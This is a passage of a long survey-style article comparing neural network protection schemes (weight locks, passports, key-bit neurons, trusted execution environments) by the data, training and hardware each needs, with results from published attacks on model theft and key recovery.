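# Comparing neural network protection schemes by the data, training and hardware they need

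## Model theft, locks and what a protection scheme can require

A protection scheme for a neural network lets the model's owner limit who can use it, even after someone else has obtained a copy. Researchers published most of these schemes between 2018 and 2024. Some alter the network so that it performs badly without a secret key, and others keep all or part of it inside secure hardware. Depending on the scheme, the owner may need the original training data, a further round of training, or a special processor in every device that runs the model. A few schemes reportedly need none of these.

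### What there is to steal

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers called weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. The network can be written as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y the output and θ the full set of weights. Training searches for good values of θ. The computer compares the network's outputs with known correct answers, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over a large set of examples.

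A neural network's architecture, meaning the number, type and shape of its layers, is often not secret, because companies commonly build on published designs. Training produces the weights, which are stored in a file. Anyone who has this file and knows the architecture can run the model as well as its owner can.

Training a neural network is expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) says that training takes large amounts of good data, often labelled by hand, powerful hardware, and experts who can design and tune the network. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, *CoreLocker* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 355 GPU-years and $4.6 million for a single training run. According to *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine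 Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), attackers usually copy a model because they lack the data, expertise, time or computing power to train one, or because they don't want to accept the licence terms or pay the fees. Another motive is to attack the owner's service. An attacker who has the weights can use them to search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model answer wrongly, and then use those inputs against the service.

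### How weights leave the owner's control

When a model runs only on its owner's servers, its weights stay there, but an attacker can still train an imitation on its answers to a large number of queries. That kind of theft needs different defences from the schemes compared here, which deal with copies of the weights.

Models leak most often through mobile apps. Developers put models on phones so that apps work offline, respond faster and keep the user's data on the device. The model ships inside the app package, which anyone can download and unpack. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, describes a simple form of theft in which the attacker decompiles the app and searches for files with common model extensions, such as .tflite for Google's mobile format.

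A company may also share its weights by agreement, licensing a model to a business partner who runs it on the partner's own servers. The owner then depends on that partner's honesty and security. In early 2024, a language model called Miqu, built by the French AI company Mistral, appeared on the message board 4chan. VentureBeat and Dataconomy (2024) reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was an older model based on Meta's Llama 2. The Decoder reported that in most tests it matched or beat the best model Mistral had released openly.

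### How many models are unprotected

The first large measurement comes from Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, presented at USENIX Security in 2021. They downloaded 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, and wrote a program that searched each package for machine learning libraries and model files. To tell encrypted files from readable ones, the program measured entropy, a score from 0 to 8 for how random a file's bytes look. Encrypted models score very close to 8, while readable ones typically score between 3.5 and 7.5. Of the 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone, 602 (41%) shipped them unprotected.

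Encryption did not help the apps that used it much. A phone has to decrypt a model before running it, so Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own device and copied the decrypted models out of memory. They report that this worked for 66% of the protected apps. That figure presumably covers only the apps they ran, because they give a lower one for the whole collection. The 18 distinct models they extracted appear in 347 apps, or 43% of all those with protected models, because many apps share the same purchased models.

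These apps are now more than six years old, and the later counts measure different things. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) crawled 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 that contained models in Google's TensorFlow Lite format. Those apps held 1,345 plaintext models and 21 encrypted ones, so more than 98% of the models were readable. That percentage is not directly comparable with the earlier 41%, which is a share of apps rather than models. The newer figure also covers only one format and app categories chosen for their link to image recognition. The search relied partly on standard file names, so it would miss models that developers had both encrypted and renamed. With an improved memory attack, the 2025 team recovered about 90% of the encrypted models, compared with a third using the earlier study's method.

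*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 count of 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple firmware and devices, with copies on different platforms counted separately. Of these, 368 (32%) exposed weights in plaintext. The other 68% were not necessarily protected, because the team's analyser recognised no encryption in any of the four storage formats, and a quick scan could not confirm what the bytes were in many of the remaining files. Compressing the weights to 8 or 16 bits each, which is common on phones, made them no harder to read. Apple ships these models as part of the operating system, so they are weak evidence of how outside developers protect theirs. It is still unclear whether app developers as a group protect their models better than they did in 2020.

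Each model file is probably worth more now that phones can run language models. According to *TZ-LLM* (2025), developing such a model may cost millions of dollars, and phones are prone to jailbreaking, in which the user removes the manufacturer's restrictions and gains full control of the system. *FlexServe* (2026) addresses a similar threat, in which an attacker takes over the operating system's kernel and reads the weights while the model runs.

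### Proving ownership and preventing use

Much of the defensive research addresses this kind of theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on models that run on the user's device and found that half of the proposed defences concerned intellectual property, compared with roughly a quarter of the attacks. The defences are either passive or active, which Lederer and colleagues call reactive and proactive.

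Passive protection helps the owner prove, after a theft, that a suspicious model is a copy. A watermark is a hidden mark that the owner puts into the model. The owner might, for instance, make an image classifier give a prearranged wrong label to any picture with a certain small square in the corner, and later try such pictures on the suspect. A fingerprint, as Sun and colleagues define it in their survey, leaves the model as it is. The owner looks for inputs on which the model behaves in a characteristic way, typically inputs close to the border between two classes, where a copy will tend to agree with the original and an independently trained model will not. (Lederer and colleagues use "fingerprint" for something else, a mark that differs from customer to customer and so identifies who leaked the copy.)

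Either way, the owner must learn of the copy or suspect it, then gain some access to it, and generally bears the burden of proof. The copy also keeps working. For example, people downloaded and tested the leaked Mistral model even though it carried a watermark.

Active protection tries to prevent unauthorised use, and it has two main forms. One is to run the model in secure hardware. The other is to lock the model by changing it so that it performs badly without a secret key. Depending on the scheme, the key may be a string of bits, a transformation that the user applies to every input, or a list of weight positions and their correct values. In the last case, the lock can be as simple as overwriting some important weights before release, which authorised users then restore with the key.

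The basic measure of a lock is unauthorised accuracy, the accuracy that an attacker gets from the protected model without the key. The natural target is random-guess accuracy, which is 1/N for N classes of equal size. On a test set with ten equal classes, for example, a network that always answers "cat" scores 10%. An unauthorised accuracy of 10% therefore meets the target for ten classes, but with a hundred classes the target is 1%, and 10% would mean that the model was still somewhat useful without the key. The 1/N rule depends on the classes being equal in size. If nine tenths of the test photographs showed cats, the network that always answers "cat" would score 90%.

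Evaluating a protection scheme also requires measuring the model's accuracy after an attempt to repair it, because an attacker may be able to improve a model that has 10% accuracy on release.

### Fine-tuning and trusted execution environments

The most obvious way to try to repair a locked model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on other data, usually in smaller steps than in the original training. Developers routinely do this to adapt a model to a new task, such as adapting a general image classifier to medical scans. Fine-tuning requires much less training than starting from scratch because most of the weights are already close to useful values. An owner may fine-tune a model to build a lock into it. In a fine-tuning attack, an attacker who has some suitable data fine-tunes the locked copy in the hope of recovering the missing accuracy.

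A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed so that the rest of the device, including its operating system, cannot read or alter its memory or code. Many phones have one built with Arm's TrustZone technology, which divides the processor's work between a "normal world" for the operating system and apps and a "secure world" for sensitive tasks. Before sending a model to the device, the owner has the device prove that the TEE is running the genuine, unmodified program, a step called attestation. The owner then sends the encrypted weights. The TEE decrypts them in its own memory, runs the model there and returns only the answer. A thief who copies the file from storage gets only encrypted weights, and one who controls the operating system should still be unable to read the TEE's memory.

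Running the whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) would protect against the memory attack on the Android apps, but a TEE usually has little memory, and fast processors such as graphics chips are often outside it. Many designs therefore use partitioned inference, which runs a small secret part of the model in the TEE and the rest on ordinary, faster hardware. Locks and TEEs can also be combined, since a TEE is a good place to store the key to a lock.

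### The three requirements

Wang and colleagues compare protection schemes by which of three things each one needs. The definitions below are slightly stricter than the column headings in their table.

| Requirement | Meaning | Who bears it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Setting up the protection takes training data, or labelled data like it | The owner, at set-up |
| Additional training | The protected model must undergo training from scratch or fine-tuning, beyond the training it would have had anyway | The owner, at set-up |
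| Hardware support | The place where the model runs must have a secure or specially built device | The device, at every use |

Additional training requires data, but a scheme can require data without additional training. For example, an owner might use a few hundred labelled images to find the weights that matter most, then change those weights directly. Additional training here means further training of the protected model itself, so training a separate helper network does not count, even if it takes hours.

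A protection scheme that requires training data can be hard to use, because the party applying the protection often never had the data. Huang and colleagues assume that THEMIS, their watermarking tool, will be used by an app store that protects models on behalf of developers and has no access to their training data. A company that buys a finished model and builds a product on it is in a similar position.

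One party does the set-up work before the model ships, and must repeat it for each major update and, in some schemes, for each new key. By contrast, every phone or server that runs the model must have the required hardware support, and the owner may control none of them. Two figures in the 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues show the difference. TensorShield, which decides what part of a model to place in a TEE, needs between 23 minutes and 1 hour 25 minutes of hardware profiling in advance. TZ-LLM, which runs a whole language model under TrustZone, makes users wait 5.2% to 28.3% longer for the first piece of output on every request.

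### The usual attacker

Claims about a lock only mean something relative to a particular attacker, and the one Wang and colleagues describe is a good standard. This attacker has all the locked model's weights, knows its architecture, and has a limited amount of data of the same kind as the training data, but does not have the key.

Assuming that the attacker can see all the weights is generous, but realistic for a model that ships inside an app. Assuming that the attacker lacks the key is more debatable. That assumption fits a thief who copies a file, but not the employee behind the Mistral leak, whose company had permission to run the model and would presumably have held the key if there had been a lock. It also doesn't fit a user who watches the memory of their own phone while an authorised app unlocks the model.

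The attacker is assumed to have limited data because, as Wang and colleagues note in passing, an attacker with enough data could train a competitive model and would not need to steal one. In their fine-tuning tests, the attacker holds 5% or 10% of the training set. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, this is 2,500 or 5,000 images.

This argument works when the thief lacks data. But Lederer and colleagues also list a lack of expertise, time and computing power as motives for theft. Someone with plenty of data but few machines still gains from a stolen model if repairing it takes less computing power than training a new one. Training a rival to GPT-3 would take 355 GPU-years, which few people could manage however much text they had collected.

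## A published table comparing seven schemes

Wang and colleagues compared requirements in order to place their own lock, CoreLocker, among its rivals. They presented the work in May 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Their table covers six earlier schemes:

- Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) train a network that works properly only with a key stored in a trusted chip.
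- Chen and Wu (2018) train a network together with a secret module that transforms every input. Inputs that skip the module get wrong answers.
- Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) add "passport" layers, which need secret values to work.
- AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), "Pyone et al." in the table, train on images whose pixels they have shuffled with a key. Users must shuffle their own images the same way.
- Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AdvParams*, alter a few dozen weights of a finished network.
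- Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *NNSplitter*, alter a few hundred weights, which they find by an automated search.

CoreLocker removes the weights that score highest on a simple measure of size, typically the top 5%, and uses them as the key. In the rebuilt table below, "yes" means a scheme needs the listed item.

| Scheme | Data access | Additional training | Hardware support |
|---|---|---|---|
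| Chakraborty and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and Wu | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| AprilPyone and Kiya | Yes | Yes | No |
| AdvParams | Yes | No | No |
| NNSplitter | Yes | No | No |
| CoreLocker | No | No | No |

The text accompanying the original table lists only two schemes that need additional training (Chen and Wu's, and AprilPyone and Kiya's), while the table lists four. The table is probably right, since Xue and colleagues had already written that all four require retraining.

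### Why fewer requirements would help

According to Wang and colleagues, one advantage of a lock with no requirements is that it fits any trained network, even if the owner has no training data. They tested CoreLocker on six architectures, including the language model BERT and an image transformer, all set up as classifiers. Unauthorised users got accuracy close to chance each time, for example 25.3% with four classes and 1.4% with a hundred.

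This matters less to an owner who has yet to train the model, because they have the data and are about to pay for a training run anyway. Lederer and colleagues advise owners to ask early on whether they already have a trained model, because some locks, including Chen and Wu's, usually reduce accuracy less when they are part of the training from the start.

The other advantage is that the owner can make a new key with little work after a major update to the model. Wang and colleagues say that rival schemes typically need computationally demanding retraining or fine-tuning, although their own table shows that AdvParams and NNSplitter need neither. To lock an updated model again with AdvParams, the owner repeats a short calculation on 300 labelled images and changes a few dozen weights. NNSplitter takes more work because the owner has to train a separate network to choose which weights to alter.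 CoreLocker's main advantage over AdvParams here is that the owner doesn't have to keep 300 images.

To lock a model again after an update, the owner has to compute a new key and distribute the whole model again. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, a later paper from the same group, call this unsustainable where updates come daily or even hourly. Their newer lock, AdaLoc, confines every update to the weights that make up the key, so the owner only has to send out a new key. They also report that updates can undo earlier locks, with unauthorised accuracy as high as 87.01% in their tests.

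### Earlier comparisons

Two of the three columns had already appeared in a 2021 table by Xue and colleagues, which compared AdvParams with the same four older schemes under the headings "require additional training" and "require hardware support". The ten cells that appear in both tables match. AdvParams was the only scheme in the 2021 table with "no" in both columns. It no longer stood out in this way in 2024, when Wang and colleagues added a column for data.

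The 2021 table also gave accuracies, which the 2024 table does not. These are the figures for CIFAR-10, the one dataset on which all five schemes had results:

| Scheme | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 92.02% | 10.86% |
| AprilPyone and Kiya | 92.26% | 20.01% |
| Chen and Wu | 90.61% | 0.78% |
| Fan and colleagues | 90.89% | around 10% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 89.54% | 9.37% |

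Xue and colleagues judged the schemes by the drop between the two columns. On CIFAR-10, the drop for AdvParams is 81.16 points, within about a point of Fan's and Chakraborty's schemes and well below Chen and Wu's 89.83. The drop Xue and colleagues gave for AdvParams, 87.91 points, is larger than those of three of the four rivals, but it comes from a set of traffic-sign photographs for which the table has no rival results.

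Chen and Wu's lead doesn't mean much either, because accuracy below chance gives no extra protection. An attacker who knows that the locked model is right only 0.78% of the time can rule out its answer and guess among the other nine classes. With ten classes of equal size, that guess is right 99.22/9, or about 11%, of the time. On this evidence, four of the five locks are about equally good before anyone tries to repair the model, and AprilPyone and Kiya's is weaker.

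Zhou and colleagues criticised older schemes for needing special hardware, extra parameters or special training. Instead of a table of rivals, they drew up five requirements for a lock and designed NNSplitter to meet them:

- Effectiveness: the locked model performs badly, ideally at chance level.
- Efficiency: the owner has to keep as few secret values as possible in secure storage.
- Integrity: the model still works for legitimate users.
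- Resilience: the lock withstands attempts to repair the model.
- Stealthiness: an attacker cannot tell the altered weights from normal ones.

None of the five requirements is about data. The efficiency requirement presupposes secure storage, so needing it does not count against a lock.

Lederer and colleagues, who had no access-control scheme of their own, published a table in 2023 comparing eleven schemes, grouped by whether they change the network's structure, weights or inputs. The table covers four requirements: fidelity (authorised users keep their accuracy), protection effectiveness (unauthorised users lose it), robustness against modification, and efficiency, which here mainly means speed when the model runs. It does not cover the data or hardware each scheme needs.

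A tick in that table means that a scheme's inventors measured the property, whatever the result. Ten schemes have a tick for fidelity and nine for protection effectiveness, but only five for robustness and four for efficiency. The robustness count is probably too low, because the survey's text describes fine-tuning tests for three schemes that lack a robustness tick. The inventors did nearly all of this testing themselves, and Lederer and colleagues note that hardly any outside researchers had attacked these schemes.

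An older survey with the same first author as AdvParams, *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), went into more detail. It proposed 18 measures for evaluating schemes, mostly with watermarks in mind. None directly covers whether a scheme needs training data or secure hardware, although the survey describes hardware-based protection as costly.

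### How the choice of columns affects the result

The inventors of these schemes chose criteria on which their own scheme does well. This is understandable, since they usually set out to fix a fault in earlier schemes. The entries in the table may all be correct, but a different set of columns can put a different scheme first.

CoreLocker would do badly on Zhou and colleagues' efficiency requirement. NNSplitter reduced a network to chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 by altering 275 of its 11.17 million weights. CoreLocker's key usually holds 5% of the weights, which for a network of that size would be very roughly 560,000, about 2,000 times as many. Wang and colleagues mention the shortage of secure memory as a difficulty for AdvParams and NNSplitter, but their table has no column for key size.

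A newer table, in *LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026), shows the same pattern. *LymphNode* presents a lock that adds noise inside the network unless the input carries a hidden credential. The table compares this lock with five others on whether they need the original data or retraining, whether the owner can add the protection after training, and overhead. LymphNode has the best entry in every column. The table omits CoreLocker and has no hardware column, although LymphNode's design assumes a trusted environment, such as signed firmware, that keeps attackers away from the weights and memory.

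LymphNode's "no" for original data also needs a qualification, because the owner still needs 50 to 100 labelled images, though these can come from a public collection. Whether that counts as data access depends on the definition. The table also lists AdvParams as needing retraining, which looks like a mistake because it contradicts both Xue and colleagues and the table by Wang and colleagues. In their text, Pei and colleagues instead criticise AdvParams for needing the complete original training set, but 300 images were enough in the AdvParams experiments.

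A table in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) sorts locks by how they disguise the weights rather than by what the owner needs. If W is a layer's original weights, W′ the disguised ones and X the layer's input, then NNSplitter uses W′ = W + S, where S is zero almost everywhere. An authorised device subtracts XS to recover the correct output, XW = XW′ − XS. Other schemes in the table reorder the weights or multiply them by secret factors.

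AdvParams and CoreLocker are not in the 2026 table, but the NNSplitter formula also fits them. In CoreLocker, S is −W at the positions of the removed weights. Wang and colleagues separate CoreLocker from AdvParams and NNSplitter by its data requirement, but an attacker who wants the original weights must find S in all three.

### Missing schemes

Two of the omitted schemes matter most because they bear on whether CoreLocker is the only lock with no requirements. Deep-Lock, by Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), encrypts every weight of a network after ordinary training. Pei and colleagues list it as needing neither original data nor retraining. Lederer and colleagues cite the later journal version as NN-Lock, and in their table it is the only one of eleven schemes with a tick for all four requirements. Wang and colleagues do not cite it. However, the device must decrypt Deep-Lock's weights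 for every query, which the columns in Wang and colleagues' table would not show, and Pei and colleagues rate the scheme's overhead as high.

Chaotic Weights, by Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), swaps the positions of weights in a finished network, and the key restores the order. Xue and colleagues criticised it for moving so many weights, but not for needing training or hardware. They discussed it in their text but left it out of their table, where it would presumably have matched AdvParams with two "no" entries. Wang and colleagues also left it out, although they cite it for an estimate that a supercomputer would need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network. That estimate is weak support for CoreLocker because it comes from work on a different kind of lock.

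Other omissions make less difference. *IDEA* (2024) lists several more active schemes, including M-LOCK, SSAT and SecureNet. These three train the network on correctly labelled images that carry a secret pattern and wrongly labelled images that do not. Including them in the table would have added to the schemes that need both data and training, without changing CoreLocker's position.

### Amounts and security

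A yes/no table also hides large differences in how much each scheme needs. AdvParams used 300 labelled images, 0.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while a scheme that trains the network from scratch uses the whole set, yet both count as "yes" under data access. The schemes by Chen and Wu and by AprilPyone and Kiya also require the user to transform every input, which adds work each time the network is used. Xue and colleagues criticised this extra work, but it fits none of the three columns.

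The table also does not measure security. Wang and colleagues tested CoreLocker against attempts to repair it, but they did not run the other six schemes under the same conditions. They called CoreLocker the first work in its domain and used random removal of weights as their baseline. A year earlier, Zhou and colleagues had similarly compared NNSplitter with random alteration and with a simpler version of itself. Neither paper includes an experiment that compares its lock with competing published schemes.

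### Two disputes

The hardware column has a "no" for both NNSplitter and CoreLocker, although Zhou and colleagues keep NNSplitter's key in a TEE. CoreLocker's weights need no special chip, but Wang and colleagues suggest hardware-assisted or TEE-based management for its key. Without such hardware, the key may be open to the same kind of memory attack as the decrypted models in the Android apps.

The other dispute is whether a lock that takes little computation to make is as strong as one that takes a lot. Training can make every weight in a network depend on the key. CoreLocker removes about 5% of the weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so an attacker with some data can try to train the network to compensate for the missing weights. Wang and colleagues argue that this is hard because the network relies most on those weights.

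## Building the lock in during training

Locking a finished model by overwriting weights leaves a set of wrong values that a thief can find and correct. Locking a network during training is meant to avoid this, because the network learns to do its task only with the key present and so has no such set of wrong values.

*Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced M-LOCK, uses a thought experiment to argue for building the lock in during training. An owner could train one network on correct labels and another on wrong labels, then add a third that checks for the key and switches between them. A thief would keep the first network and delete the other two. Training a single network to do all of this removes that option, because the same weights produce the right answers with the key and the wrong ones without it.

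The argument applies only to removing the lock. It does not show that the model is protected against a thief who works out the key, which is how the most successful attacks described below work.

### Keys that change the input

In *Protect Your Deep Neural Networks from Piracy* (Chen and Wu, 2018), a secret module slightly perturbs every image before it reaches the network. A thief who copies only the network has to use raw images, on which it fails. This reverses the usual effect of adversarial examples, in which slight changes to an image make a network fail.

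During training, the network sees images in both forms. One part of the training objective rewards correct answers on processed images, another pushes the answers on raw images away from the correct label, and a constraint keeps the perturbation small. The module comes in three versions:

- Fixed: the owner draws one random pattern in advance, which adds σ, −σ or nothing to each pixel of every image.
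- Learned: training finds the best single pattern for all images.
- Generator: a small convolutional network computes a different perturbation for each image.

Chen and Wu also considered a thief who obtains matching pairs of raw and processed images and uses them to train a substitute module. One pair should be enough to copy the fixed and learned versions, because their pattern is the same for every image. Subtracting the raw image from the processed one reveals the pattern, except where a pixel has hit its maximum or minimum value. The generator should be harder to copy.

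AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, shuffle pixel values instead of adding a pattern:

1. Divide the image into square blocks, each M pixels wide.
2. Write out the values in each block as a list. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the list has 3M² entries.
3. Use the key to generate one random ordering, and rearrange every block's list in that order.
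4. Put the blocks back together.

In one scheme, ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, was trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 images. The same network without protection reached 95.45% accuracy. Each key is one ordering of the 3M² entries in a block's list, so there are (3M²)! possible keys.

| Block width M | Possible keys | Right key | Wrong key | Plain images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12! ≈ 4.8 × 10⁸ | 94.70% | 25.84% | 34.39% |
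| 4 | 48! ≈ 1.2 × 10⁶¹ | 92.26% | 20.01% | 27.11% |
| 8 | 192! ≈ 3.5 × 10³⁵⁶ | 86.98% | 14.98% | 15.70% |

With small blocks, authorised users lose less than a point of accuracy, but the stolen model still classifies about a third of plain images correctly. Large blocks bring the thief's accuracy closer to the 10% chance level, but authorised users then lose more than 8 points. The 2021 comparison by Xue and colleagues used the wrong-key figure for blocks of width 4, but a thief has no reason to shuffle images with a wrong key and would get 27.11% accuracy by leaving them unshuffled.

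Blocks of width 2 allow so few keys that a computer can try them all on a handful of labelled images. Larger blocks have too many keys for that search, but an attacker might still start from a guessed key and keep any change that improves accuracy. AprilPyone and Kiya mention this possibility and leave it to future work. As with Chen and Wu's fixed pattern, access to the preparation step is dangerous. With blocks of width 4, an attacker who has that access can design an image with 48 different values in one block, have it shuffled, and read the entire ordering from the result.

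M-LOCK's secret pattern is a visible stamp, such as a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Ren and colleagues stamp about half of the training images. The owner gives the unstamped half wrong labels, using either the same label every time, the next label in the list, or a random label.

The choice of rule matters a lot. With random labels and the bright-pixel stamp, the CIFAR-10 network scored 90.41% on stamped images and 8.06% on unstamped ones. The same rule largely failed on a set of German traffic signs, where the network was still right on 49.36% of unstamped images. (The text of the paper puts the failure rate on unstamped signs above 90% for all three rules, which contradicts its own table.)

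The next-label rule gave the lowest unauthorised accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 1.48%, but it may be the weakest of the three. If the network has learned to answer with the label after the correct one, a thief who notices this from a few examples can shift every answer back by one label. That would presumably restore accuracy to around 90% without the stamp.

### Passports

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *[Extended version] Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, started from a problem with watermarks. They showed that an attacker can find a second watermark that a watermarked model already satisfies, without changing its weights, which makes it unclear who owns the model. Forging a 256-bit watermark this way took about 50 seconds, and forging one based on specially labelled images took about 100 seconds. Neither attack needed training data, and the standard checks detected the forged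 marks as well as the real ones on the original task.

The forgery works because the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the watermark. Fan and colleagues therefore designed a secret, the passport, that the model needs in order to work. Many networks multiply the intermediate values z in each channel by a scale γ and add a shift β, giving γz + β. Training normally finds γ and β directly. In a passport layer, the network instead computes them from the passport and the layer's weights. A wrong passport produces wrong scales and shifts, and the errors spread through the later layers. The passport can be random patterns or features that another trained network extracts from chosen images.

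Fan and colleagues tested random and reverse-engineered passports and report that accuracy fell sharply with both. In AprilPyone and Kiya's comparison on CIFAR-10, the passport network scores 94.62% with the genuine passport and 10% without it.

These tests don't cover every way of getting past a passport. To run the network, a thief needs working values of γ and β, but they don't have to come from the genuine passport. Even if every layer of a standard ResNet-18 were a passport layer, there would be fewer than 10,000 of these values, compared with about 11 million weights. A thief with labelled images could try to fit them directly and leave everything else unchanged. This would need some data, unlike the watermark forgeries, but it would involve fitting far fewer values than training the whole network.

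### Key bits inside the network

A lock can also act on the neurons, so that users don't have to alter their inputs. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) propose such a lock, EdgePro, in *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*. The owner picks some neurons at random and trains the network to work only when their outputs are held at secret values. The owner then has to protect only the neurons' positions and values, along with a scale factor for each layer.

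Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, had already tied this kind of lock to a chip. Their scheme is called HPNN, for Hardware Protected Neural Network. Each protected neuron has a key bit K, which is 0 or 1. The neuron first computes its pre-activation, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and the key bit determines whether the sign flips:

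z = (−1)ᴷ(Ax + b)

Here x is the input to the layer, A is the neuron's weights and b is the constant. The result goes through ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The owner chooses the key, trains the network with the flips in place, and publishes the weights. Authorised users have a trusted chip that stores the key and performs the flips.

For example, a network might have two protected neurons and receive the input x = (2, 1). The first neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 and has key bit 0. The second computes −x₁ − x₂ + 1 = −2 and has key bit 1. The network's score is the first neuron's output minus twice the second's. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog".

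| Key | After the flips | After ReLU | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), correct | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | −1 | Dog |
| (0, 0) | 3, −2 | 3, 0 | 3 | Cat |
| (1, 1) | −3, 2 | 0, 2 | −4 | Dog |
| (1, 0) | −3, −2 | 0, 0 | 0 | Undecided |

The key (1, 1) is wrong but still gives the right answer here. In a full-sized network, the damage from a wrong key depends on how many neurons have key bits and how much the network relies on those neurons. Chakraborty and colleagues report that unauthorised use lowered accuracy by 73.22% to 80.17% across the networks and datasets they tested.

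*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes HPNN's weights as intrinsically tied to the key, because the key is used in every training step. Judging by the algebra, however, the owner could lock some layers just as well after training.

Let s be the neuron's sign, either +1 or −1, and define B = sA and c = sb. The pre-activation is then Bx + c, the same form as in an ordinary neuron. If an ordinary training step would change B by d, the same step with the flip in place changes A by sd. This changes B by s²d, which equals d because s² = 1, so B develops exactly as it would in normal training. The starting weights are random and usually symmetric around zero, so flipping them doesn't change their distribution.

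An owner could therefore train such a layer normally, then reverse the signs of A and b for every neuron with key bit 1. In the example, the second neuron is equivalent to an ordinary one that computes x₁ + x₂ − 1. This works when each neuron has its own weights, but it can fail in a convolutional layer, where many neurons share one set of weights and those with different key bits would need different signs. The "yes" entries for data and additional training in the table by Wang and colleagues describe the lock as HPNN's inventors built it, but a version of it might need neither.

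### Recovering HPNN's key

*Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, Design Automation Conference, June 2024) presents an attack on HPNN that needs no training data. The attacker has the published weights and a working device, such as one bought legitimately. The attacker cannot read the key from the chip but can run any input on the device and see the scores it returns.

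The attack works because flipping a sign doesn't move the point where a neuron's value is zero. Once the attacker knows the key bits of the earlier layers, they can find that point on their own copy of the model. They then take a small step to each side of it, in a direction that leaves the other neurons in the layer unchanged. ReLU gives zero on one side, so the device's output changes only on the other, and which side that is reveals the key bit.

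In the two-neuron example, the second neuron is at zero when x = (1, 0), and the device returns a score of 2. Moving to (1.1, 0.2) leaves the first neuron at 2 but takes the second neuron's unflipped value to −0.3, and the device returns 1.4. Moving the other way, to (0.9, −0.2), takes the unflipped value to 0.3, and the device still returns 2. The second neuron is therefore active when its unflipped value is negative, so its key bit is 1.

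This only works if the attacker can find an input direction that moves one neuron by itself. Often no such direction exists, for example when a layer has more neurons than an earlier one. In that case, Li and colleagues replace the unknown flips with adjustable numbers between −1 and 1 and fit these to the device's outputs on random inputs. They check the result against the next layer and correct the least certain bits before continuing.

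The attack recovered every key bit in all twelve test cases. These are the results for the largest key on each network:

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with the key | Average accuracy with wrong keys | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
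| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

With the key, an attacker can reverse the signs in the weights and run the model on any hardware. Random wrong keys barely lowered the accuracy of the two larger networks, so a thief could have used them without recovering the key. Chakraborty and colleagues reported drops of more than 70%, and the difference is probably because Li and colleagues protected far fewer neurons. Li and colleagues' results show that keys of these sizes can be recovered, but how much effort a longer key would take is less clear. For the ResNet, lengthening the key from 128 to 196 bits increased the number of queries more than fourfold.

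The attack also depends on access to the device's scores. A device that returned only the top label would hide most of the small changes the attacker looks for.

### What the owner and user have to do

The inventors of these locks all made them part of the main training run:

| Scheme | Data | Training | Work at every use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Wu | Training images, raw and processed | Full run with an added penalty for correct answers on raw images | Perturb the input |
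| AprilPyone and Kiya | All 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, shuffled | 200 passes through the set | Shuffle the input |
| M-LOCK | Full training set, about half with wrong labels | Full run | Stamp the input |
| Fan and colleagues | Full training set | Full run with passport layers | Compute scales and shifts from the passport |
| HPNN | Full training set | Full run with the flips in place | Flip signs on the chip |

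AprilPyone and Kiya say that shuffling causes no noticeable delay in training or use, whereas they describe the overhead of passport layers as significant.

Each trained model works with one key, so giving customers different keys requires training a separate model for each key. With AprilPyone and Kiya's method, each model has to process the equivalent of 10 million images during training. The owner could give every customer the same key, but then one leak would unlock every copy. HPNN may not need the retraining, because reversing signs in a finished model would be enough to change the key in layers where neurons don't share weights.

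### Using the device as the key

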